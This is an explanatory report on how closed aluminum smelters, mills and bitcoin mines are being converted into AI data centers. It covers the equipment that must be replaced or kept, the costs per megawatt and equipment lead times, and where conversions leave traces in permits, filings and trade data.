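# Equipment, permits and hiring: the traces left when heavy-industry sites are converted to AI computing

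## Why are old smelters, mills and bitcoin mines becoming AI data centers?

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers for training and running AI models. It uses a lot of electricity around the clock, and a developer who asks a utility for a large new grid connection may wait years for it. Many aluminum smelters, steel mills and paper mills, which also used a lot of electricity, have closed, but the power lines that served them often remain. Bitcoin mines, which are halls or sheds of computers that earn digital currency by winning a continuous guessing contest, also have large grid connections, and some are already in closed factories. Developers are now converting both kinds of site to AI data centers. The change counts as a conversion whether the AI computers go into the old buildings or into new ones on the same land.

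Factories were becoming data centers before the AI boom. *Shuttered Factories Reborn As Data Centers* (Kaye, 2019), an American public radio story, reported from a former aluminum plant in Massena, New York, where a data center was bringing the town new hope and some new worries. Since then, owners' expectations of what they can sell such sites for have changed. *Alcoa courts data center industry* (Ritenbaugh) reports remarks by Bill Oplinger, chief executive of the aluminum producer Alcoa, who said the company had always planned to sell its disused sites. He is now trying to work out what each one is worth "in a data center world".

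### What a site offers and what it lacks

The Hawesville smelter, on the Ohio River in Kentucky, is a good example of what a buyer gets. It opened in 1969, and Century Aluminum closed it in 2022. In February 2026 Century sold the site to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that has expanded into data centers. The land came with high-voltage transmission lines, a substation that was still energized, a connection to the regional network and about 480 megawatts of available power, according to *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026), which drew on federal filings. The site also has more than 250 acres to build on, according to TeraWulf's announcement, carried in tEDmag's *TeraWulf acquires brownfield sites in Kentucky and Maryland*.

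A megawatt, or a million watts, measures how fast a site can use electricity. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) gives the utilities' rule of thumb that a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, can power about 750,000 homes. By that rule, the Hawesville connection could power about 360,000 homes.

The substation is the fenced yard where the transmission lines end. Power arrives there at high voltage, commonly above 100,000 volts. A power transformer, which can weigh hundreds of tons, lowers the voltage to a medium level to carry power around the site. Smaller distribution transformers near the buildings lower it again, to the few hundred volts that most equipment uses. At each stage, breakers and switches, together called switchgear, route the power and cut off a section when something fails.

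Only part of that power reaches the computers. This part is called the IT load, or often the critical IT load. Cooling takes most of the rest, and some is lost as heat in the transformers and wiring. Dividing a facility's total power capacity by its IT load gives its peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Suppose TeraWulf could draw all 480 megawatts at Hawesville and built to a peak PUE of 1.2. The IT load would be 480 ÷ 1.2 = 400 megawatts, leaving 80 for cooling and losses. At a peak PUE of 1.5, the IT load would be 320 megawatts. The PUE that operators advertise is usually an annual average, which tends to be lower than the peak because cooling needs the most power on the hottest afternoons. The headline figure in an announcement may describe either the grid connection or the computers, and the two can differ by the output of a small power plant.

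Apart from its power connection and land, an old smelter has little that an AI tenant wants. Its heat escaped through roof vents, but AI chips need cold air or liquid delivered directly to them. Its wiring was built for a few enormous loads rather than the thousands of small ones in a data center. It is unlikely to have enough fiber-optic capacity, or backup generators and the air permit to run them, and its workers have usually left. A bitcoin mine is more suitable because it already holds computers, but miners build cheaply. Many cool their machines with fans and outside air, and few owners pay for backup power because a mine can switch off when power is short.

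Some sites have the added advantage of a nearby river, such as the Ohio at Hawesville and the St. Lawrence at Massena, though whether a data center uses much water depends on its cooling design. Old industrial land can also be polluted. Massena contains three major federal cleanup sites, contaminated mostly by past aluminum production and manufacturing, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026).

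### The sales of 2026

When Century idled its Hawesville smelter in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, it expected the stoppage to last nine to twelve months, as Ritenbaugh recounts. It never restarted the plant. The company then won a federal grant of up to $500 million for a new smelter, which Kentucky's government hoped to host. Century chose Oklahoma in January 2026 and later sold Hawesville to a computing company.

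US trade policy strongly favored domestic aluminum in those years, and the tariff on most aluminum imports reached 50 percent in June 2025. Bell, in *Century's Hawesville smelter sale in the context of US primary aluminum*, places the sale in the context of this increased protection and persistent trouble with electricity costs. A smelter needs cheap power at a predictable price because its margins are thin, while an AI developer can pay much more. Plautz cites a 2025 forecast by the consultancy Grid Strategies that data centers will add about 90 gigawatts of demand to the US grid through 2030, and industry and manufacturing about 30.

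AI developers can outbid other buyers for an old smelter because the site is a small part of what they spend and can save them a year or two of waiting. According to the cryptocurrency news outlet ForkLog, TeraWulf paid $200 million for the site and gave Century a 6.8% minority stake. Excluding the stake, that is about $420,000 for each available megawatt. The federal project at Paducah, also in Kentucky, has a budget of $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts of data center, or roughly $56 million a megawatt. The comparison is rough because the Paducah budget includes a power plant, but it puts the cost of an old smelter with a live substation at under one percent of what a developer may go on to spend.

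In early 2026, Alcoa was offering ten closed or curtailed sites to data center developers as part of a plan to raise between $500 million and $1 billion by selling assets. Its chief executive, William Oplinger, expected the first sale by the end of June and thought two more might follow quickly.

That first sale has been delayed. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) identified the site as Massena East, a smelter that Alcoa shut in 2014, and the buyer as NYDIG, a bitcoin mining firm. Oplinger expected the deal to close by midyear. In mid-September, Alcoa was still "very close" to selling, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026). It is unclear whether the sale has closed since then.

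While the parties talked, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very largest kind, on July 14 (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The order pauses certain state environmental permits for the largest projects while officials write new rules, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026). It was still in force in October. Marcellus Drilling News, an opinionated gas-industry publication, overstated the order's effect when it concluded that New York had made the Massena land illegal to develop.

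The town's own process has continued anyway. In September the Massena board voted 3–2 against a six-month local moratorium. By the end of November, a consultant to the planning board had identified engineering firms to help with the environmental reviews (North Country Now, *Massena Planning Board facing further scrutiny after engineering firms identified*). The town then scheduled a hearing on a local law to govern data centers (North Country Now, *Town of Massena holding public hearing Thursday, Dec. 3*).

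The US Department of Energy owns the uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, which shut in 2013. In July 2026 it chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop the 1.8-gigawatt campus on the land, with completion expected in 2031. The main attractions are the 3,550 acres of land and a landlord who wants the project built, rather than a spare grid connection, since the project includes 2 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation. Cleanup will continue alongside the project, and the department expects to finish it in 2065. The department has similar plans for former nuclear sites in Ohio and South Carolina.

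### Three kinds of conversion

How much an outsider can see depends heavily on what the developer does with the old buildings. There are three possibilities:

- **New computers in the old hall.** The owner takes out the bitcoin machines, or clears the factory floor, and installs AI computers with as few changes to power and cooling as possible.
- **A rebuilt hall.** The walls and roof stay, and nearly everything inside them is new. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI put its computers into a closed appliance factory, and part of the bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, belongs here too.
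- **A new hall on the old land.** The developer keeps the connection and the acreage and builds from the ground up. The old plant may come down, or stand empty next door.

Massena already has a bitcoin mine in its former aluminum plant, and it could get a new data center as well. The mine has grown to more than four times its original size since 2017. The data center now proposed to the town would cover 1.5 million square feet and use 635 megawatts, equal to roughly 70% of the output of the nearby Moses-Saunders hydroelectric dam, New York Almanack reports. The plan for such a large new building suggests that the old potrooms, the long sheds where a smelter makes its metal, are not suitable for the project.

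No one seems to have counted conversions by kind, so any claim about which is most common depends on the named deals. Among the big industrial sites sold or offered in 2026, building a new hall on the old land looks like the usual choice. That is the plan at Massena and Paducah, and TeraWulf's emphasis on buildable acres suggests the same for Hawesville. Bitcoin mines are more mixed, because their halls are newer and already wired for computers. Conversions inside existing buildings are probably undercounted, because a new hall needs a site plan and attracts reporters, while an owner who swaps machines inside an existing shed may never have to announce it.

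### Where traces appear, and who looks for them

A trace is any sign of a conversion that an outsider can observe. Most traces appear in trade data, local records or overhead imagery. Trade data cover equipment that crosses a border. Customs agencies count goods by customs code, the international tariff number for each type of good, and a bill of lading lists the shipper, recipient and contents of a single shipment. Local records include building and air permits, planning applications, property deeds and, for convenience, company filings to grid operators and securities regulators. Overhead imagery comes from satellites, aircraft and drones, and includes thermal imagery, which maps the heat from roofs and cooling equipment. Job advertisements fall outside these categories but can be just as informative.

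Residents are often the first to read the local records because they have the most immediate reason to. In Massena, a group from the neighboring Mohawk community of Akwesasne has led the opposition to the new data center, and more people came to the September meeting than the room could hold. Opinion there is mixed. People spoke for more than two and a half hours at a special board meeting in early December, and North Country Now's *Data center proposal finds moderate support* described a decidedly different tone at times.

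Listed American companies report major events to investors on Form 8-K, a securities filing that privately held owners do not make. Century's 8-K on the Hawesville sale ran to 39 pages, according to the trade publication CDRecycler. Century also kept its stake, which its chief executive said in Century Aluminum's *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* allows it to "remain connected to the project". A second listed company therefore has a reason to mention the site in future.

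Someone who searches Massena's town records for "NYDIG" alone might well miss the 635-megawatt plan, because the company that submitted it is North Country Colocation Services, which runs the bitcoin mine there. That company is presumably NYDIG's affiliate or partner, since Marcellus Drilling News reports that Alcoa's buyer has been on the site since 2017 and wants to build a campus of exactly that size.

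Researchers use the same material to estimate how much computing power a company or country has, and if governments ever agreed to limit AI, inspectors might use it to look for undeclared sites. For now, journalists probably have the most practice reading it. Misdary (2026), in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*, reported on the Greenidge bitcoin mine on Seneca Lake, New York, which has more than 20,000 computers and has renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power. The state grid operator's records showed that the company had requested an additional 200 megawatts of power, but the state's environmental regulator told Misdary that it had received no new applications relating to a change from mining to data center operations. The grid request did not establish what the power was for, and the link to AI came from a statement on the company's own website.

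## Which equipment must be replaced, and which can be kept?

A grid connection such as Greenidge's can feed almost any load, but the equipment between the connection and the computers is more specialized. AI computers give off a lot of heat in a small space, and the companies that rent them usually expect uninterrupted power. Most of the work in a conversion therefore goes into cooling and electrical gear, although a few owners of bitcoin mines have installed AI chips with little of either.

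The bitcoin miner Riot Platforms is converting space at its bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, for the chipmaker AMD. The first lease covers 25 megawatts of IT load, which is a convenient size for an example.

### From the chip to the outside air

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so computers drawing 25 megawatts give off about 25 megawatts of heat. With direct-to-chip liquid cooling, the heat passes into a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels that sits on the chip. Liquid flowing through the channels carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. There the heat passes into the building's separate water loop. The two liquids never mix, because dirt from a large building's pipes could clog the cold plates. The building loop carries the heat to the chiller yard, where it escapes into the air.

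A short formula gives the amount of water that has to move:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Warming one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.19 kilojoules, which is water's specific heat. If the water warms by 10 degrees as it passes through the hall, removing 25 megawatts of heat, or 25,000 kilojoules a second, requires a flow of 25,000 ÷ (4.19 × 10), or about 600 kilograms (600 liters) a second. The water recirculates, so the site doesn't consume this much, but it needs large pumps and pipes. At 2.5 meters a second, a single pipe would have to be more than half a meter across. Letting the water warm by 20 degrees would halve the flow.

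A paper or steel mill may once have pumped that much river water, so its intake could be worth keeping. A smelter or an air-cooled bitcoin mine is unlikely to have a water system of the right size, and neither has pipes to where the racks will stand.

Liquid cooling removes only part of the heat. Memory, power supplies, storage and network gear usually have no cold plates, and they produce 10 to 30 percent of the heat, according to *Retrofit and Modernization Strategies*, guidance from ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers. In a 25-megawatt hall, the air system therefore has to remove 2.5 to 7.5 megawatts. A building that already has air-handling units can often keep them for this job.

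The equipment needed in the chiller yard depends mainly on how warm the cooling water can be. The latest AI chips can be cooled with water at 45°C, according to ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*. Outside air is nearly always cooler than that, so a dry cooler, which is a large radiator with fans, can do most of the cooling without refrigeration. Evaporating some water helps on very hot days. For a retrofit, ASHRAE usually recommends combining dry coolers, which run for most of the year, with chillers, which use compressors to make cold water and start only in the hottest weather. In a cool climate, a site full of liquid-cooled chips might have no chillers.

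Some coolant distribution units do not need the building loop. They release the chips' heat into the hall's air, and the old air system removes it. ASHRAE describes these units as a possible upgrade path for older buildings but advises against using them at scale because they are inefficient. An old hall could therefore house a small liquid-cooled installation without new outdoor cooling equipment, if the hall's air system had enough spare capacity.

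### When air stops being enough

Whether air cooling is enough depends on the power used in each rack, the cabinet about two meters tall that holds the computers. ASHRAE says older data centers were designed for 5 to 10 kilowatts a rack. Mining racks use around 10 kilowatts, according to *From Bitcoin to AI* by the technology analyst Bajarin (2025). A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips uses about 135 kilowatts, according to IREN, a bitcoin miner that now also rents out AI computing.

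The same heat formula shows why high-power racks are hard to cool with air. A cubic meter of air weighs only about 1.2 kilograms, so removing 135 kilowatts from one rack with a 10-degree rise in air temperature would take about 11 cubic meters of air a second. The front of a rack is roughly 1.2 square meters, so the air would have to blow through it at more than 30 kilometers an hour. A 10-kilowatt mining rack needs only a light draft. Water carries roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same temperature rise, so a little over three liters a second would remove the same 135 kilowatts.

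Bajarin considers liquid cooling mandatory above roughly 30 to 40 kilowatts a rack, while ASHRAE advises against relying on air alone above about 50. The thresholds probably differ because engineers tolerate different amounts of noise and fan power. The difference matters little for the densest machines, which far exceed both figures. Nvidia's earlier GB200 family already required direct-to-chip cooling (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024, *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*). IREN has designed its newest halls for up to 200 kilowatts a rack, and ASHRAE expects one-megawatt racks soon.

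Owners who want these machines therefore have to install liquid cooling, but those who will accept fewer chips in each rack have more choice, as some bitcoin miners have found.

### From the transmission line to the rack

Conversions are most likely to keep the power equipment closest to the grid. The power transformers in a data center's substation are typically rated between 50 and 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) each, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. An MVA is close to a megawatt, with a usual allowance of about 5 percent for the difference. A campus that draws 150 megawatts could run on two 80-MVA transformers, but many owners would buy a third so that the campus could keep running if one failed, an arrangement engineers call N+1. A 2N arrangement has two complete sets of equipment, each able to carry the whole load.

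From the substation, power travels at medium voltage, commonly between 11,000 and 35,000 volts, until it is close to the hall. Distribution transformers of 2.5 or 3 MVA then lower it to 415 volts. The reason for using so many small transformers, and for placing them so near the racks, becomes clear from the current. Large sites use three-phase power, which three conductors share, and for that:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

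Leaving aside the 5 percent, 25 megawatts is about 440 amperes at 33,000 volts, which ordinary power cables can carry, and about 34,800 amperes at 415 volts. The low-voltage side of a data center usually handles 4,000 to 5,000 amperes per circuit, so the load has to be split into at least seven circuits. Conductor losses grow with the square of the current, and the current at 415 volts is about 80 times larger, so sending the power across the site at that voltage would waste more than 6,000 times as much energy in a cable of the same size.

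A 3-MVA transformer supplies about 4,200 amperes at 415 volts, which matches the switchgear. The computers alone would need nine. The whole facility draws 30 megawatts at a peak PUE of 1.2, so it needs eleven, or twelve with a spare. An owner who wants two full supply paths needs roughly twice as many. A large campus may need hundreds of these transformers, while its substation has only a handful of power transformers.

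The next group of equipment keeps the computers running when the grid fails. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe designs that place a diesel generator of matching rating beside each distribution transformer. The generators take about a minute to start, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches to batteries within about 10 milliseconds. The batteries usually last five to ten minutes. Power then goes through distribution units at the racks and into the computers.

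Thousands of chips may start and stop work in step during AI training, and each can briefly draw up to 50 percent more than its rated power, according to ASHRAE. In an ordinary data center, machines tend to peak at different times, which keeps the total load steadier. Old switchgear with enough capacity for the average load may therefore trip when an AI job starts, unless the owner adds spare capacity or fast energy storage near the racks.

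### Why a smelter's rectifiers cannot feed racks

A buyer might hope to use a smelter's power equipment, which is some of the largest in industry. Smelters make aluminum by passing direct current through pots of molten material. Each pot needs only four or five volts, so the plant connects many pots in series to form a potline. A line of 200 pots at 4.5 volts each needs 900 volts, and at 150,000 amperes it uses 135 megawatts. Rectifiers beside the potrooms convert the grid's alternating current to direct current.

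Data centers are also starting to use direct current. ASHRAE recommends that designers plan for 800 volts DC at the racks, because the higher voltage needs less copper and fewer conversions. The 900 volts from an old potline is nominally close to that.

Smelter pots and computing racks draw power differently, though. The pots are connected in series, so the same current passes through all of them, and the rectifiers hold that current steady while the voltage varies with the number of pots in use. Racks are connected in parallel. Each draws its own current, which may change within milliseconds, and all of them need a steady voltage. If a rectifier kept supplying the same current when the chips drew less, the voltage would rise until equipment failed or shut down.

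Scale is also a problem. The imaginary potline above could power 1,000 racks of 135 kilowatts, each drawing about 170 amperes, but they would all share one supply, so a short circuit in a single rack could draw current from the whole bank of rectifiers. To protect workers, ASHRAE advises owners who install bigger transformers to keep fault currents below 10,000 amperes. A potline carries many times that in normal operation. An engineer could in principle fit new controls, split up the supply and add protection and batteries at every step, but the owner would then have bought most of a new power system and would still depend on old rectifiers.

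The alternating-current equipment is worth more, because a data center can use the transmission lines, power transformers and perhaps some medium-voltage switchgear once the rectifiers are disconnected. This equipment may also be more dependable than a bitcoin mine's. Metal can freeze in a smelter's pots if the power is out for more than a few hours, so smelters had good reason to pay for spare transformers and more than one line. At a steel mill, the arc furnace's own transformer is as specialized as a potline rectifier, but the substation that supplies it is useful.

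### What a bitcoin mine lacks

A bitcoin mine's main weakness is reliability. In *Converting a bitcoin data center into an AI-focused data center* (Eisenband, 2024), an engineer at the consultancy Ramboll said that a mine typically lacks building reliability, backup power and cooling.

Many miners earned money from grid operators by switching off on request, but AI tenants pay for uninterrupted power. An outage costs a miner some revenue, while Bajarin warns that a single power fluctuation can crash a training run that has been going for days. According to the same analysis, data centers often install backup generation equal to 1.2 to 2 times the IT load. For a 25-megawatt IT load, this means 30 to 50 megawatts, or 10 to 17 generators of 3 megawatts each.

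A second transmission line is much harder to add than a spare transformer. An owner with space in the substation can add a transformer, though it may take years to arrive. A second line can take years to permit and build, and the owner does not control the land it crosses. Many mines rely on one or two lines, and those with only one may never meet the standard the largest tenants ask for.

AI servers need much less floor area than mining machines for the same IT load. Mining machines drawing 25 megawatts fill 2,500 racks at 10 kilowatts each, while AI servers drawing the same power fit in about 185 racks at 135 kilowatts each. Some of the freed space goes to coolant distribution units, batteries and switchgear. Weight is harder to accommodate, since a liquid-cooled rack can exceed 1,800 kilograms and many mines are light sheds. ASHRAE recommends a structural review of raised floors and says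 that racks above 1,500 kilograms may need reinforcement.

It is less clear whether a mine has to replace its distribution transformers. Bajarin says it does, because mines typically run at 208 to 240 volts and AI needs 480 or more. But ASHRAE recommends 240/415-volt distribution for AI retrofits, which means 240 volts between each phase and neutral and 415 between any two of the three phases. A mine that runs its machines at 240 volts may therefore already have suitable transformers, while one that runs them at 208 probably does not.

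### The halls that kept their air cooling

The best evidence that an owner can skip most of this work comes from IREN's bitcoin mines in British Columbia. On a November 2025 earnings call, Kent Draper, the company's chief commercial officer, said that workers convert the mines to AI by removing the bitcoin machines and their racks, then installing standard data center racks and power distribution units. He said this takes weeks and that the cost is "not material". The fans, the building and apparently the transformers stay.

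In March 2026, IREN (2026) announced orders for more than 50,000 of Nvidia's current B300 processors for its air-cooled data centers at Mackenzie, British Columbia, and Childress, Texas, with installation due by the end of the year. The B300 belongs to the same generation as the GB300, which needs liquid cooling. Childress is in a hot part of Texas, so air cooling does not depend on a cold climate.

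Air cooling works because its limit applies to the rack rather than the chip. On a call in August 2025, IREN said more than 20,000 of the similar B200 chips would fit into the 50 megawatts at its Prince George site. That is up to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and everything else. These servers usually hold eight chips, so each needs perhaps 20 kilowatts. Air can still cool a rack with one or two of them, and an old mine has plenty of floor space to spread them out.

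Air-cooled halls also leave more of the grid connection's power for computers. IREN reported a PUE of 1.1 in British Columbia, while an analyst on the same call quoted about 1.4 for a liquid-cooled hall in Texas. Draper said the Texas figure was close to a peak value and the actual PUE would be lower. A 50-megawatt connection supports about 45 megawatts of IT load at a PUE of 1.1 and 36 megawatts at 1.4. Climate probably explains much of the difference, since IREN expected liquid-cooled halls in British Columbia to average well under 1.2.

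The disadvantage of air cooling is that the chips sit farther apart. A GB300 rack links 72 chips over very short copper connections, and ASHRAE explains that a cluster runs faster when its chips are within about a meter of one another. IREN markets its air-cooled halls to customers who want clusters of 500 to 4,000 chips, and its liquid-cooled halls to the biggest AI laboratories and cloud companies. An air-cooled conversion can run AI, but it is probably a poor place to train the largest models.

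At Prince George too, more visible work followed the quick swap inside the old halls. By August 2025, IREN was buying backup generators and UPS systems for every AI deployment at the site. The company thought many uses did not need them, but some customers wanted them. It was also putting up a new 10-megawatt liquid-cooled building there for more than 4,500 GB300 chips.

The Canadian bitcoin miner HIVE plans what amounts to a rebuild of its hall in Boden, in northern Sweden, even though it started there in 2018 with graphics processors, the type of chip that AI also uses. It used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The Energy Mag's *HIVE Lines Up Swedish AI Lease* (2026) reports that the plan is for up to 10,000 GB300 chips in racks of as much as 150 kilowatts, with a mixture of direct-to-chip and air cooling. That is about 140 racks. Cold outside air makes it easier to get rid of heat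 once the water has carried it out, but it does not change how much air can pass through a rack. HIVE's main argument for keeping the building is speed. Its chief executive, Aydin Kilic, told Datacenter Forum that reusing infrastructure brings in cash much faster than building on new land.

The only new equipment that every conversion needs is therefore the computers, suitable racks, the power units that feed them and faster network cabling. Whether a site also needs liquid cooling depends on how many chips go into each rack, and whether it needs backup power depends on the tenant. Even if an outsider finds neither at a bitcoin mine, the owner may still be running thousands of AI chips there.

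### What each kind of conversion needs

| Equipment | New computers in the old hall | Rebuilt hall | New hall on the old land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line and substation | Keep | Keep, perhaps with a spare transformer | Keep, perhaps with a spare transformer |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Keep | Keep some and extend | Mostly new |
| Distribution transformers | Keep if the voltage fits | Mostly new | New |
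| Generators and UPS | Only if the tenant wants them | New | New |
| Racks, power units and network cabling | New | New | New |
| Cooling | Keep the fans and vents | New liquid system; old air units may stay | New |
| Floor and structure | Keep | Strengthen where needed | New |

In practice, only a bitcoin mine suits the first kind of conversion. The owner of a potroom or a paper hall must either rebuild it or start again nearby.

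Keeping the old building saves less money than it might seem. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that space in a data center costs far less than the electrical and cooling equipment that serves it. They also report that Meta demolished a data center that was still under construction because its design could not supply enough power to each rack. A smelter built in the 1960s is even less likely to suit AI computing.

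ASHRAE warns that drawings of existing facilities are often out of date and advises owners to trace every breaker connection and pipe by hand before designing a retrofit. This could take a long time in a factory that several owners have altered over fifty years. Keeping the shell makes most sense when it is recent, has a strong concrete floor and can save months of construction. Otherwise, a new hall on the same land offers the same grid connection with fewer compromises.

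### What the work costs per megawatt

Companies often disclose what they spend on a conversion, and the figures vary widely. Blockspace's *Riot inks AI hosting deal with AMD* reported that Riot estimated $3.6 million a megawatt for its first 25 megawatts at Rockdale. Cipher, another bitcoin miner, expects to pay $9 million to $11 million a megawatt at its Barber Lake site in Texas, where the tenant is the AI cloud company Fluidstack. Loadline's *Riot Rockdale* (2026), an independent analysis for investors, compares the two figures. In a November 2025 question to IREN, an analyst put the cost of Horizon, the company's new liquid-cooled halls at Childress, at $14 million to $16 million a megawatt.

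| Work | Cost per megawatt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building an ordinary air-cooled bitcoin mine | A few hundred thousand dollars | Bajarin |
| Adding redundancy to an air-cooled AI hall in British Columbia | About $2 million | IREN |
| First 25 MW at Rockdale, in an existing building | $3.6 million | Blockspace |
| Typical liquid-cooled AI data center | $6–8 million | Bajarin |
| The same with high redundancy | $10–13 million | Bajarin |
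| Barber Lake, 168 MW of IT load | $9–11 million | Loadline |
| Horizon, with 100 MW clusters | $14–16 million | IREN |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Barber Lake will have as much as 244 megawatts of total capacity for 168 megawatts of IT load, a ratio of 1.45. Its cost falls to between $6.2 million and $7.6 million per megawatt when measured against total capacity. Draper said part of Horizon's cost is for the extra infrastructure needed to join 100 megawatts of computers into a single cluster, which many customers would not need. A low figure may also mean that the tenant is paying for some of the equipment.

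The AI computers are a separate expense, and they cost more than the buildings. IREN ordered $5.8 billion of computers and networking for its 200-megawatt contract with Microsoft, or $29 million a megawatt. At that price, saving a few million dollars on cooling matters less than having the hall ready when the chips arrive.

Riot's first phase is cheap largely because it uses what was already at Rockdale. Riot expected the 25 megawatts to cost about $90 million, while at Barber Lake's rates they would cost between $225 million and $275 million. Loadline cautions against applying the lower figure to the rest of the campus. Rockdale has five air-cooled buildings and two where the mining machines sit in tanks of cooling fluid. Loadline could not establish which type of building AMD's computers went into, or whether Riot's figure covers the same work as Cipher's.

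Owners have reason to start with the easiest space, since the first tenant can have the best building and any spare transformer and cooling capacity. Once these are taken, each further megawatt needs more new equipment. Tenants may also become more demanding, as IREN's did when they asked for backup power in halls that had run without it. A hall that suits one generation of chips may be too weak for the next.

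A first phase sometimes covers the cost of fiber, design work and control systems that later phases share, which may make the next hall cheaper instead. Riot's plans at its other Texas site, Corsicana, suggest that it expects to need more than another light retrofit. *Riot Expands AMD Deal to 50 MW* (The Energy Mag, 2026) reports that Riot has redesigned its standard building there to support 168 megawatts, and Loadline adds that the owner can configure the new design entirely for liquid cooling.

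## Do orders for transformers, switchgear and chillers show up in trade data?

Trade data rarely leads an outsider to a particular conversion. A hall like the one Riot has designed for Corsicana needs dozens of distribution transformers, along with switchgear, pumps and outdoor cooling equipment, and the owner has to order most of it months or years ahead. Customs agencies record whatever is imported, but one site's order is small compared with a country's imports. Much of the equipment comes from domestic factories or arrives by truck, and a site that keeps its substation can do without the biggest transformers.

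### Lead times in 2026

The most often quoted lead times are 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for a generator step-up transformer, which raises the voltage of a power plant's output. Both come from a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025. The firm's own summary, *Mind the gap* (Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske), gave 143 weeks for step-up transformers and noted that the wait for a power transformer had just fallen by 10 weeks. More than a year later, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) still presented 128 weeks as the current average. The step-up figure hardly matters for conversions, because only an owner who also builds a power plant needs that kind of transformer.

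Newer estimates of lead times for power transformers vary with size. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026), from May, gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026), from March, puts large units well beyond 24 months in most major markets, with some specialized ones approaching 36 to 48. Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), from November, gives an average of 2.5 years, but this may well be the older figure of 128 weeks, rounded.

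The average lead time has probably fallen since mid-2025. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers was 30 percent below demand that year, and its *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* puts the 2026 shortage at 15 percent. One broker, Patrick Tarver, denies that there is any shortage. In POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, he says he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. He has an interest in saying this, because he adds 12 to 15 percent to the factory price, but his figure is close to Rystad's for most units.

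Analysts disagree on how long buyers waited before the boom. Fayyaz gives 7 to 14 months for large power transformers before the pandemic, while Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* gives 24 to 30 months. The two figures may cover different sizes. Wood Mackenzie finds the worst shortage at 100 MVA and above, just over the size of the 80-MVA units in the earlier example of a 150-megawatt campus. A buyer of an 80-MVA unit should probably expect to wait 12 to 30 months.

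Distribution transformers arrive sooner. Driver (2026), in *The constraints that cause lead time delays for data centers*, cites a Wood Mackenzie average lead time of about 30 weeks, down from more than 100 in 2023. Driver, whose company sells electrical equipment, notes that the average includes the small pole-top units that serve houses. Contractors tell him that the large ground-mounted, three-phase units data centers use take 40 weeks or more. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports 40 to 65 weeks, based on one national contractor's orders in 2026. Kizhakedath (2026), in *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market*, attributes a longer figure of one to two years to the US Department of Energy, but that figure describes the market in 2024.

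Lead time estimates differ most for switchgear. *Supply chain*, by the construction consultancy Linesight, found that lead times for switchgear and similar equipment were heading toward 30 to 40 weeks in much of the American market in 2026. The contractor that Foley & Lardner cite was waiting 52 to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear, and McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* also gives up to 80 weeks. Driver's contacts report two to three years for medium-voltage equipment built to data center specifications. Linesight combines low and medium voltage, which probably explains part of the gap. Standard designs also arrive sooner than custom ones.

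| Equipment | Lead time | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest | Rystad Energy, May 2026 |
| Distribution transformers, all kinds | About 30 weeks | Driver, August 2026, citing Wood Mackenzie |
| Distribution transformers, large three-phase | 40–65 weeks | Foley & Lardner, one contractor's 2026 orders |
| Switchgear, low and medium voltage | Low 30s to 40 weeks | Linesight, 2026 |
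| Switchgear, medium voltage | 52–80 weeks | Foley & Lardner, one contractor's 2026 orders |
| Chillers and other cooling equipment | About 26–40 weeks | Linesight, first quarter of 2026 |
| Large generators | 100–105 weeks | Linesight, 2025 into 2026 |

Large generators took only 60 to 70 weeks in 2024, according to Linesight. They now take about as long as the biggest transformers.

### When the substation stays

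An owner with a live substation, such as TeraWulf at Hawesville, may be able to start without buying a power transformer. The longest wait is then for backup generators, which take about two years. If the tenant doesn't want backup power, the longest wait is for switchgear and distribution transformers, which may take seven months to a year and a half. An air-cooled swap like IREN's in British Columbia needs neither, so the owner waits mainly for the computers.

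Trade data is less useful for finding conversions because they tend to keep the site's large power transformers, the electrical equipment most often imported. Imports supply roughly 80 percent of the large power transformers that Americans buy but only 50 percent of the distribution transformers, according to the Climate Leadership Council. Imports of large transformers are therefore more likely to reveal a data center built on an empty field than one in an old smelter.

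An owner may still buy a new transformer as a spare, or because they don't trust ones that are fifty years old. Expansion also requires new transformers. The additional 200 megawatts that Greenidge requested in New York would need about 210 MVA of capacity, or three 80-MVA units without a spare. But even an owner who needs more capacity may not import anything, because some developers are refurbishing older equipment while they wait, as pv magazine reported in May 2026. A new power transformer at an old site is therefore a fair sign that the owner wants more power or reliability, but the lack of one is not evidence against a conversion.

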